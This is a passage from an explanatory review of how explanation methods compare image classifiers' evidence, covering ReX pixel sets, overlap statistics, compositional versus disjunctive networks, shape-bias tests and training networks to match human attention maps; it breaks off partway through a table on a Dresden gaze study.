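Kelly and colleagues gave fifteen networks, three from each of their five families, the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, half from the validation set and half from the test set. They ran ReX with the same settings and random seed each time to find a minimal sufficient pixel set. They expressed each set's size as a share of the image because the networks accept images of different sizes.

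On the validation photographs, the average set covered about 5% of the image for EVA Giant, 13% to 14% for the three versions of ResNet-152, and 23% to 25% for the Inception networks. The table shows one network from each family.

| Network | Accuracy | Set size, correct answers | Set size, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge | 89.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
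| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.2% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% |

Set sizes also differed significantly between networks of the same family, except in the Inception family. One of the larger vision transformers averaged 15.6%, more than any ResNet, although the other two were close to 10%.

Set size may partly reflect how well a network tolerates masking. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may also result from overfitting, where a network has learned peculiarities of its training images. Either could explain why EVA's sets are smaller than Inception's, but the sizes alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

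For all fifteen networks, the sets were larger when the answer was wrong. Less accurate networks also tended to have larger sets, so pooling all the answers would have exaggerated the effect of being wrong. A statistical model that allowed for differences between networks estimated the effect at 2.6 percentage points of the image, with a standard error of 0.4. A smaller check on Caltech-256, another collection of labelled photographs, gave an estimate of 3.3 points.

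Kelly and colleagues propose using set size as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it would be a weak one, since the averages for EVA Giant differ by only 1.3 points. The effect may also come from uncertainty, because a network may need more pixels to rank one label first when two are close, and such cases are probably more common among mistakes. Kelly and colleagues leave the role of confidence to future work and acknowledge that wrong ImageNet labels may have affected the result.

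### Low overlap between the sets

Kelly and colleagues also measured how much the sets overlapped for the best network in each family, using photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The table gives the average Dice coefficients.

| | ConvNeXt | ViT Large | ResNet-152 | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt | | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ViT Large | | | 0.23 | 0.23 |
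| ResNet-152 | | | | 0.28 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but its pixel sets overlap more with the two transformers' sets than with ResNet's or Inception's. In a photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five models' sets shared any pixels.

Some of the low values follow from the sizes of the sets. If one set covers 5.2% of an image and the other 22.4%, as for EVA Giant and Inception, Dice can't exceed 0.38, even when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. If both were scattered at random, Dice would be about 0.08. The observed 0.14 is still low compared with a maximum of 0.38, but less so than compared with a maximum of 1.

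Size also affects the higher values. Random sets as large as those of ResNet and Inception would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.17, while random sets as large as those of EVA and ConvNeXt would have one of about 0.06. The observed values are almost the same for the two pairs (0.28 and 0.29), so EVA and ConvNeXt exceed chance by much more. The chance estimates are rough because they use average sizes, and models can exceed chance simply because most photographs have an object near the middle.

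Low overlap also doesn't prove that two networks rely on different evidence. ReX can find several sufficient sets in one photograph, but this comparison used only the highest-ranked one. Suppose two networks can both recognise an ox from either its head or its flank alone. If the head ranks slightly higher for one network and the flank for the other, Dice is 0, even though the networks could be using the same evidence. Running ReX twice on one network with different random seeds would show how much overlap to expect when the network hasn't changed.

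High overlap can be just as hard to interpret. In an example from Kelly and colleagues, an EVA network gave a photograph its official label, "home theater", while two ConvNeXt networks labelled it "television". The sets for EVA and one ConvNeXt network were similar in size and position, so the regions can't explain why the answers differ. Both names may be reasonable for a room with a large screen.

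The best network from each family labelled the grey fox "hyena", so comparing the networks offers no contrast here. The cause may be something they share, such as the photograph itself or ImageNet's training images of foxes and hyenas.

### Compositional and disjunctive networks

A single region per photograph can't show how a network combines its evidence. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied this by counting regions for 13 networks on the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

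They began with the beam search behind structured attention graphs, which finds small combinations of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They then removed patches from each combination one at a time until the confidence fell below half of its original value. The smaller combinations this produced are called sub-explanations.

Suppose two networks each need the same four patches to reach the 90% mark. In network A, removing any one patch leaves 80% of the original confidence, removing two leaves 60%, and removing three leaves 35%. In network B, removing any one patch leaves 30%. Network A therefore has ten sub-explanations above the 50% mark, four with three patches and six with two, while network B has none.

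Jiang and colleagues call a network like A compositional because it builds its answer from many parts, and losing one only lowers its confidence. A disjunctive network needs fewer patches for a confident answer and can use any of several combinations, but its confidence falls quickly when a patch is missing from the combination it is using. Both can recognise a partly hidden object, the compositional network from the parts that remain visible and the disjunctive network from another combination, if one is still visible.

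| Network | Sufficient combinations per image | Patches in each | Sub-explanations above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The transformers in the table are compositional unless they are distilled, while the ResNets are more disjunctive. ConvNeXt-T has many small combinations, like a disjunctive network, but also thousands of sub-explanations.

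The averages may not describe a typical photograph. Six patches have only 62 smaller combinations, so ten sets of six could provide at most 620 different sub-explanations. ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must come largely from images with far larger combinations, or from counting the same combination more than once. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks use similar features in many images, and that the trends appear only over a large dataset.

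Kelly and colleagues object that a region can pass the confidence threshold without producing the original label. This objection is even more serious for sub-explanations, which need only half of the original confidence. The threshold also depends on each network's original confidence, so two networks' counts can differ partly because one network tends to be more confident.

### Normalisation and distillation

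Jiang and colleagues changed the networks one part at a time to find out why the counts differed. This gives much stronger evidence of a cause than comparing finished networks that differ in many ways.

Reducing the area each layer covers lowered the number of sub-explanations by about 40%, and changing the normalisation had a larger effect. Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network to keep training stable. Batch normalisation, which most older convolutional networks use, rescales each feature map separately. Layer normalisation, standard in transformers, rescales across all the feature maps, and group normalisation rescales within groups of them.

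| Normalisation | ConvNeXt-T with small filters | Swin-T with small windows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Group | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Batch | 673 | 943 |

The table gives the number of sub-explanations above 50%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced this number by 78% in both networks, while accuracy fell by only half a point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strongly active feature maps dominate the answer. Measurements of the last layers fit this explanation.

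Distillation trains one network to imitate the answers of another. Distilling from a convolutional network made the transformers DeiT-S and PiT-S behave more like convolutional networks. The number of sub-explanations fell from 2,408 to 468 for DeiT-S and from 3,862 to 334 for PiT-S.

The researchers also retrained five of the networks with three random seeds each. DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 1,257, so the random seed alone can change the count substantially. The distilled version still had far fewer, at 432. The networks with altered normalisation were not among the five, but the 78% drop appeared in two different designs and is larger than this variation. The number of sub-explanations therefore depends on both design and training, and the choice between convolution and attention (the operation transformers use to exchange information between patches)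 matters less than it first appears.

### Showing one network another network's region

Cross-testing, another test by Jiang and colleagues, helps when one network's map highlights the ox's head and another's highlights the flank. They compute an attribution map from the first network, reveal the photograph to the second network with the map's most important regions first, and record the second network's insertion score. If both networks can use the head, the second will recognise the ox from it, even if its own map highlights the flank.

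The networks start from different levels of confidence, so the researchers adjust the scores:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $s$ is the insertion score, $t$ is the network's average confidence on complete photographs, and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. For example, a network with $s = 0.62$, $t = 0.80$ and $b = 0.02$ has an adjusted score of $0.60/0.78 = 0.77$.

Networks usually scored higher on the maps of networks of the same type than on those of other types. Distilled transformers were closer to convolutional networks than other transformers were. The scores were asymmetrical. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 on VGG-19's maps, while VGG-19 scored only 0.65 on ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use.

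The asymmetry could also arise because newer networks handle incomplete photographs better, whichever parts are visible. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DeiT-S was still 70% accurate when half of the image regions were missing, while a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%. The adjustment accounts for confidence on complete and fully blurred photographs, but not for how a network handles partly blurred ones. Revealing random regions of the same size to both networks would help distinguish the two explanations.

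### Training data, input size and baseline

Networks can use different regions for reasons other than architecture. All fifteen networks finished their training on ImageNet, but many had first trained on other datasets. EVA Giant is also very large, so its small sets could be due to its size, its earlier training or its design.

Training data can change how a transformer processes an image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that large transformers learned to combine nearby patches in their early layers when trained on a huge private collection of photographs, but not when trained only on ImageNet. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares maps of three transformers, ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, which have nearly the same design but different training methods. The maps for all three highlighted relevant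 parts of the object, but the highlighted areas were distributed differently.

Input size matters partly because ReX stops dividing at pieces of about 10 pixels, however large the image is. Ten pixels are 0.02% of a 224 by 224 image but only 0.007% of a 384 by 384 image, so ReX can trim the set more finely for a network with larger inputs. A larger image also contains more detail, which could let a network recognise an object from a smaller part of it.

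Changing the baseline value can reverse the order of two architectures. Jiang and colleagues repeated their search on four networks, setting hidden patches to grey instead of blurring them.

| Network | Patches needed, blur | Patches needed, grey | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 297 | 234 |
| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5,360 | 769 |
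| LeViT-256, distilled | 5.5 | 6.3 | 254 | 235 |

With a blurred baseline, Swin-T needs more patches than ResNet-50, but with a grey baseline it needs fewer. Its lead in sub-explanations shrinks from 24 times as many to about six times, and ConvNeXt-T's from 18 times to about three. The broad conclusion that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are more compositional still holds, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the baseline.

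Attribution maps can also depend on the baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) show in *A-FMI* that maps from integrated gradients on VGG-19 change considerably when a white or random image replaces the black baseline. A fair comparison of two networks requires using the same baseline for both, but that isn't enough, because the baseline may suit one network better than the other.

### Attribution methods that suit one architecture better

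In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Göller, Amjad and colleagues removed some of these confounds by training VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on the same photographs, with the same preparation and input size. They used three 80-class subsets of ImageNet and saved ten versions of each network during training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, which gave 90 networks in total.

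They then tested two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns and estimates how much each pattern contributes to the answer. One measure was sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when someone alters the photograph slightly. Lower sensitivity is better, because a map that changes after a tiny edit is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

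Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and rose slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny late in training. This contradicts the abstract, which describes sensitivity as falling during training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Tiny had the lowest sensitivity of the three and VGG-16 the highest. With CRAFT the order was reversed, and VGG-16 had the most stable maps. Which architecture appears to have the most reliable explanations therefore depends on the method.

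Grad-CAM's maps were also most concentrated for VGG-16 and least concentrated for ConvNeXt-Tiny, with ResNet-50 in between. These maps suggest that ConvNeXt uses more of the image than ResNet, but Kelly and colleagues found the opposite with ReX. For two of the three ConvNeXt networks, ReX returned sufficient sets less than half as large as for any ResNet. The two studies used different networks, and a concentrated map is not quite the same as a small sufficient set. But the disagreement shows that saying one network uses more of the image than another means little without naming the method.

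Transformers cut an image into patches, which can leave grid-like patterns in their attribution maps, as Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) explain in *DAVE*. These patterns can stay much the same across photographs, so they reflect the network's construction more than its evidence for a particular answer. Grad-CAM assumes that positions in a late layer correspond to positions in the photograph. Raghu and colleagues found that this correspondence was much stronger in the last layer of their transformers than in that of their ResNets.

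*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on seven transformers and one convolutional network. The methods' ranking on the convolutional network did not reliably carry over to the transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best against bounding boxes on most of the networks, but comparison with precise outlines showed that the box test was too easy. Two methods designed for transformers could be used on only one of the seven transformers. Testing a single convolutional network is enough to show that a ranking may fail to carry over, but not to establish what holds for convolutional networks in general.

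Jiang and colleagues repeated their cross-tests with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. All seven other networks had higher insertion scores with VGG-19's maps than with their own. ConvNeXt-T, for instance, scored 0.75 with VGG-19's maps and 0.63 with its own. A map that accurately ranks the evidence one network uses should normally score higher on that network than a map made from a different one. Score-CAM probably worked better on VGG-19, so a difference between its maps for VGG-19 and for another network may reflect the quality of the maps rather than the regions the networks use. When the researchers used their main method, iGOS++, with a blurred baseline, each network did best with its own maps.

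### The same region for different reasons

Even a perfect map would show only which region a network used, not which features within it. If two networks rely on the same patch of an elephant's side, one for the wrinkled skin and the other for the curve of the back, they may make different mistakes. The first might misclassify a wrinkled grey blanket as an elephant, and the second might fail to recognize an elephant that is lying down.

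Researchers have tried to separate the two cues with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A program might redraw a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, for example. If a network answers "keyboard", it counts as following the shape, and if it answers "elephant", the texture. Its shape bias is

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

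where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of images it classified by each cue. Answers that match neither cue don't count. The standard test has 1,280 images made from 160 sources of shape and 48 of texture, in 16 broad classes.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find several faults in this test. The program that makes the images doesn't balance the two cues, so the keyboard is hardly recognisable in the picture of the keyboard and the elephant. The ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that recognises 80% and 20%.

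The usual scoring also ignores every class outside a small list. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of the networks' classes, convolutional networks recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted list. For the same images and networks, the shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list.

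Two other studies question whether the images isolate texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that follows it may not depend on texture alone. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the background texture from cue-conflict images without changing the object's outline, and shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so a high shape-bias score may partly reflect how much distracting texture the images contain.

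Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images that test shape and texture separately. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and another ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, test texture. The score is based on the correct class's rank among all classes, with 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A network gets one score for each cue, so weak use of both no longer looks like a strong preference for one. People also agreed more about what the new images showed, with agreement on texture rising from 0.29 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the shape and texture scores now come from different classes, so a gap between them may partly reflect how hard those classes are.

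Shape bias also depends on training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks trained with and without a sequence of images modelled on how human vision develops, and attributes a shift towards using shape to that training. So a difference in shape bias between two trained networks, like a difference in the regions they use, is not by itself evidence about their architectures.

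These tests measure a network's general tendency but don't show why it made a particular mistake. A network with a strong texture bias may still have used the outline of the elephant in a particular photograph, and finding out requires editing that photograph.

### Reconstructing what the network encoded

*Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) adds a picture of what the network encoded in the highlighted region. It trains a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild the photograph from the classifier's last convolutional layer. The decoder's input does not include the photograph. The reconstruction loses fine detail, and features that the classifier encoded wrongly may appear as something else.

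A Grad-CAM map then decides which parts of the reconstruction to show:

$$p_c(i,j) = \big(1 - m_c(i,j)\big) + m_c(i,j)\, y(i,j)$$

Here $m_c$ is the map for class $c$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the reconstruction. The result is white where the map is 0 and shows the full reconstruction where it is 1. In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook a neon sign for a television. Grad-CAM showed only which region the network had used, while the reconstruction contained a rectangle like a television screen. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few neon signs, a cause one would not infer from the location alone.

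In a survey to test the method, people guessed the classifier's answer for 30 photographs. They saw each photograph with one type of explanation and chose from four classes or "I just can't tell". Forty people saw the reconstructions and 58 saw Grad-CAM maps.

| Explanation | Right guesses, classifier wrong (14 photographs) | Right guesses, classifier right (16 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 95.9% |
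| Perception Visualization | 35.0% | 75.5% |

On the classifier's mistakes, the people who saw Grad-CAM did much worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because they named an object they could see in the photograph. The reconstructions helped with mistakes but made correct answers harder to guess, so the method is more useful to someone who already knows that the answer is wrong, which is the situation it was designed for. Over all 30 photographs, the two groups did about equally well, at 57% for the reconstructions and 55% for Grad-CAM. However, more people gave up on the survey with reconstructions, which may have left a more motivated group.

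A reconstruction shows what information the layer contains, but the classifier may not have used all of it. For example, the skin of the elephant may appear in sharp detail even if the final layers did not use it. The decoder may also fill gaps with what is common in its own training images. When Giulivi and colleagues retrained it on a different dataset, though, the reconstructions in their examples kept the features that explained the mistakes. Comparing two classifiers would require a separate decoder for each, and either the classifier or its decoder could cause a blurry reconstruction.

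### A protocol for comparing two networks

These problems suggest the following way to compare, say, a ResNet with a ConvNeXt.

1. Decide whether the claim is about two particular networks or about their architectures. For a claim about architecture, train both on the same images and labels, with the same input size and training method. It is better still to change one part at a time, as in the normalisation experiment.
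2. Train several copies of each network with different random seeds. The smile classifiers of Bang and colleagues used different parts of the face even though they were replicates. If two copies of the ResNet overlap with a Dice coefficient of 0.35, a value of 0.30 between the ResNet and the ConvNeXt is unremarkable. If the copies overlap at 0.80, it suggests a real difference.
3. Choose the photographs at random and explain the same target class for both networks. Report separately the photographs that both classify correctly, those that only one gets wrong, and those that both get wrong.
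4. Use at least two attribution methods that work in different ways, and at least two baselines where a baseline is needed. Check each method on each network with insertion and deletion tests. A network should score higher with its own maps than with random maps or those of the other network.
5. Report the size of the regions together with their overlap, and compare the overlap with what chance would produce for regions of that size.
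6. Show each network the other's region, and a random region of equal size as a control. If both recognise the object from either region, low overlap is poor evidence that they need different parts of the photograph.
7. Where the regions agree, edit the shared region to separate the cues. Remove the texture in one version and scramble the outline in another, then compare how much each edit lowers each network's class score.

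## Whether a mismatch with human regions explains an error

Comparing two networks doesn't require knowing which region a person would use, but explaining one network's mistakes usually does. The network's reliance on pixels a person wouldn't have used can explain its mistakes only if this reliance is less common when the network is right. Similarly, if 70% of patients with a disease drink coffee, we can't link coffee to the disease without knowing what share of healthy people drink it.

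### The base rate

About 70% of the ImageNet-A errors that Li, Li and colleagues examined showed no overlap between the highlighted region and the object, but there were too few correct answers to compare. Suppose the figure for correct answers were 60%, or 20% (both are invented). The likelihood ratio states how much more common a mismatch is among errors than among correct answers:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{no overlap} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{no overlap} \mid \text{right})}$$

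The ratio is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.2, in the first case and 0.70/0.20, or 3.5, in the second. The table shows the effect for a network that classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly.

| | 60% of correct answers have no overlap | 20% of correct answers have no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no overlap | 140 | 140 |
| Correct answers with no overlap | 480 | 160 |
| Chance of an error if there is no overlap | 140/620 = 23% | 140/300 = 47% |
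| Chance of an error if there is overlap | 60/380 = 16% | 60/700 = 9% |

Without a map, the chance of an error is 20%. A mismatch raises it to only 23% in the first case, but to 47% in the second. The second is a useful warning, although the classifier's answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

The table also gives an upper limit on how many errors the mismatches could explain. In the first case, if the photographs without overlap had the same error rate as the others, the network would still get about 98 of them wrong, so the mismatch could explain at most about 42 of its 200 errors. In the second case, the limit is about 114.

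A high ratio can also arise when mismatches cause no errors. Many objects in ImageNet-A are small, which makes them hard to recognise and easy for a coarse map to miss. In the next made-up example, the share of mismatches depends only on the size of the object.

| Object | Errors | Errors with no overlap | Correct answers | Correct answers with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 160 (80%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
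| Large | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| All | 250 | 170 (68%) | 750 | 330 (44%) |

The ratio is exactly 1 among small objects and also among large ones. It is 1.5 for all the photographs together because small objects account for most of the errors and most of the mismatches. A fair test therefore has to compare correct and wrong answers on objects of similar size.

### A study of letters

The most direct support for a link between mismatches and errors comes from a study of written characters instead of photographs. In *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 32 graduate students as they identified single characters on a screen. The characters were the Latin letters A to J and twelve characters from Devanagari, a script used for many official languages in India.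 Many had decorative flourishes that don't help to identify the character. The students could take as long as they liked before pressing a key and reading the character aloud.

For each character, the team combined the fixations of the students who had identified it correctly, giving more weight to longer ones. They compared the result with a map from a small network of six convolutional layers, modelled on AlexNet. Ordinary Grad-CAM left some of the network's maps blank, because the weighted sum of the feature maps was negative everywhere. The team therefore replaced the single weight for each feature map with the gradient at each position:

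$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

When the network classified a character correctly, its map highlighted much the same parts as the students had looked at, but when it was wrong, the map highlighted other parts. Ralekar and colleagues suspect that flourishes caused these errors. People made similar mistakes. One participant looked mainly at an elongated part of a decorated G and failed to recognise the letter.

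This is the pattern the explanation requires, but the team judged it by eye and reports no counts, so the likelihood ratio could be 3.5 or 1.2. Someone who knows which characters the network got wrong may also be quicker to see a mismatch in those characters.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by changing the regions the network used, which is a better test than looking for a pattern. They retrained the network with an added objective that penalised the squared difference between its map and the fixation map. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.67% on Devanagari and from 78.0% to 81.20% on Latin letters, and both gains were statistically significant. In one example, the probability of the correct label rose from 0.06 to 0.70.

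These gains amount to about 13% fewer errors on Devanagari and 15% fewer on Latin letters. If misplaced regions had caused most of the errors, and the training had corrected those regions, many more errors should have disappeared. Even the errors that did disappear may have had another cause. The added objective might have helped regardless of what the fixation maps showed, for instance by making it harder for the network to memorise its training images. The team did not test this by training a control network on fixation maps from the wrong characters.

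### More accurate networks agree less with people

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps and found that more accurate networks agreed less with people. One might expect the reverse if using human regions prevented errors. ClickMe players painted over the parts of an image that helped a network, VGG-16, name the object, and a pixel's importance is the share of players who selected it. Clicktionary, the older version with a human partner, covers only 200 images, but Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable.

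For each image, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the human map and the network's gradient map. To measure how well people agreed with one another, they split the players at random into two halves, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this number, so a score of 100% would mean that the network agreed with people as well as the two halves agreed with each other.

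The highest score was 38%, for the convolutional network DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, scores fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with a top-1 accuracy of 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with an accuracy of 63%. Only half of the 84 networks scored higher than a single map made by averaging all the ClickMe maps, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture and is the same for every photograph.

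By this measure, the regions the ConvNeXt used usually match human regions poorly even when its answer is correct. Most of its answers are correct, so its low average score must come mainly from them. Even if it had scored zero on every error, its correct answers would average only about 26%, assuming it was about as accurate on the ClickMe images as on the rest.

Fel and colleagues compared networks with one another and did not separate right answers from wrong ones within each network, so a network's agreement with people could still be lower on its errors. For example, the ConvNeXt could agree with people less than DenseNet121 does overall, and also agree with them less on the photographs it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

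Some of the decline in agreement may also come from the gradient maps. The team chose them because they work the same way on every network and need no settings. But Bang and colleagues found much lower overlap with gradient maps than with Grad-CAM, and newer networks may produce noisier gradients without using different pixels.

A further experiment avoids this problem because it uses no maps of the networks. The team showed 199 online participants photographs from Clicktionary, half of which showed animals. Each photograph revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had found important, against a background of noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to report whether the picture contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the team compared how fast people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. More accurate networks again tended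 to be less like people. BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%, matched people most closely.

Fel and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Recent networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, or they may exploit shortcuts in the dataset. Volkov and colleagues' new annotations showed that EVA-02 tends to repeat ImageNet's wrong labels, which fits the second reason. A network that has learned such patterns can gain accuracy from cues that no person would use.

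### The neural harmonizer

The same team also trained networks to agree with the ClickMe maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks and blurs a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so the comparison covers both fine details and broad areas. The function $z$ subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta_j$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the loss terms.

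Suppose a human map has four cells, with values 5, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so after both steps the values are 1.73, 0, 0 and 0. A network map of 50, 10, 10 and 10 gives the same result and has no penalty, because only the pattern counts. A network map of 1, 1, 1 and 5 has its peak in the wrong cell, and the penalty for a four-cell map is then 2.45.

The team trained four networks in this way on ImageNet, using the classification loss alone for images without a ClickMe map. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its top-1 accuracy was 4% higher than that of the version trained only to classify. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 agreed with people much more but was barely more accurate.

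Some of the rise in agreement is expected, because the training rewards the network when its gradient map matches the human one, and the team then uses gradient maps to measure agreement. The training may also change the maps more than it changes the evidence the network uses, as Akter and colleagues warn in their tumour study. However, the harmonised transformer also behaved more like people in the animal experiment, which its training did not target, and this suggests that the training really changed how it used the pixels.

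The harmonizer leads to much the same conclusion about explaining errors as the study of letters. Greater agreement with people can come with fewer errors. But agreement more than doubled while accuracy improved only slightly, so most of the errors must have had a cause other than the mismatch, or one that better agreement did not remove.

### A vision transformer tuned on human fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, updating only the weights of the attention layers, about a third of the total. The human maps came from the mouse movements in Salicon. For the network's own map, Knights used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final summary of the image.

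Agreement with the human maps improved on all five measures. A control network given the same maps paired with the wrong images improved less, so the gain depended on where people had looked in each photograph. Before tuning, the network gave more attention to large objects than to small ones, the reverse of what people do. After tuning, it gave slightly more attention to small ones.

Accuracy stayed the same after tuning. On ImageNet, the results were 222 times as likely if tuning had no effect on accuracy as if it had one (a Bayes factor of 222). The Bayes factor was 243 on distorted ImageNet images and 89 on ObjectNet, a collection of images with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

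The training almost guaranteed this result, so it is weak evidence that agreement with people and accuracy are unrelated. One of the two training objectives penalised any change in the final summary, and the part of the network that turns this summary into a label was frozen. If the summary hardly changes, the labels can hardly change either. The result does show that an attention map can move towards the human one while the answers, including the wrong ones, stay much the same, so a mismatch in such a map would be a poor explanation for those errors.

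Knights also tried the procedure on a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of attention rollout. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and top-1 accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes the failure to the lack of separate attention layers in convolutional networks. But the harmonizer improved both agreement and accuracy for a ResNet-50, so the training procedure is a more likely cause than convolution.

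### Right answers from other regions

A network may use a region that people ignore and still have good evidence. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) describes two examples from a vision-language model that answered questions about photographs. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, people attended to the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered that the court was clay. In a picture of a rowing boat, people attended to the body of the boat, while the model used the oars and the splash to correctly work out that the rowers were going backward.

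The same model wrongly answered that both sexes used a men's restroom. Its map highlighted the sinks and missed the urinal. Every restroom has sinks, so they don't indicate who uses it, whereas a court's colour is strong evidence of its type. The error differs from the correct answers in relying on an uninformative cue. A comparison with human regions shows whether a cue is informative only when people happen to choose all the informative parts.

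The mismatch in such cases may also come from the attribution method. Shen measured a rank correlation of 0.25 between the model's maps and human ones. Earlier research with a different attribution method found −0.20 on the same collection of human maps, though perhaps with a different model and selection of images. In Shen's insertion tests on blurred photographs, with up to 30% of the patches restored, the human maps scored 0.50, GLIMPSE's 0.42, and those from the five other methods no more than 0.32. On average, then, restoring the parts that people had marked recovered more of the model's confidence than restoring the parts that its own maps ranked highest.

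### Gaze, drawings and network maps in Dresden

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, lists three possible reasons for low agreement between people and a network. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misrepresent which parts it used, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. Measuring agreement can't show which reason applies, so the researchers tested how useful each region was.

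One study used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. In an earlier study, 25 people had classified these photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and had outlined the part they considered most relevant. Grad-CAM and XRAI estimated which regions a ResNet-152 relied on. The researchers then kept the most important 5% of each image according to gaze, outlines, Grad-CAM or XRAI, and covered the rest in black.

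In one experiment, 24 new participants saw a label and then one of these fragments, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The ResNet classified the same fragments, and the last column gives the share of object photographs for which its top five labels included the right one.

| Source of the region | People's errors, objects | People's errors, rooms | People's errors, landscapes | ResNet top-5 accuracy, objects |
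|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
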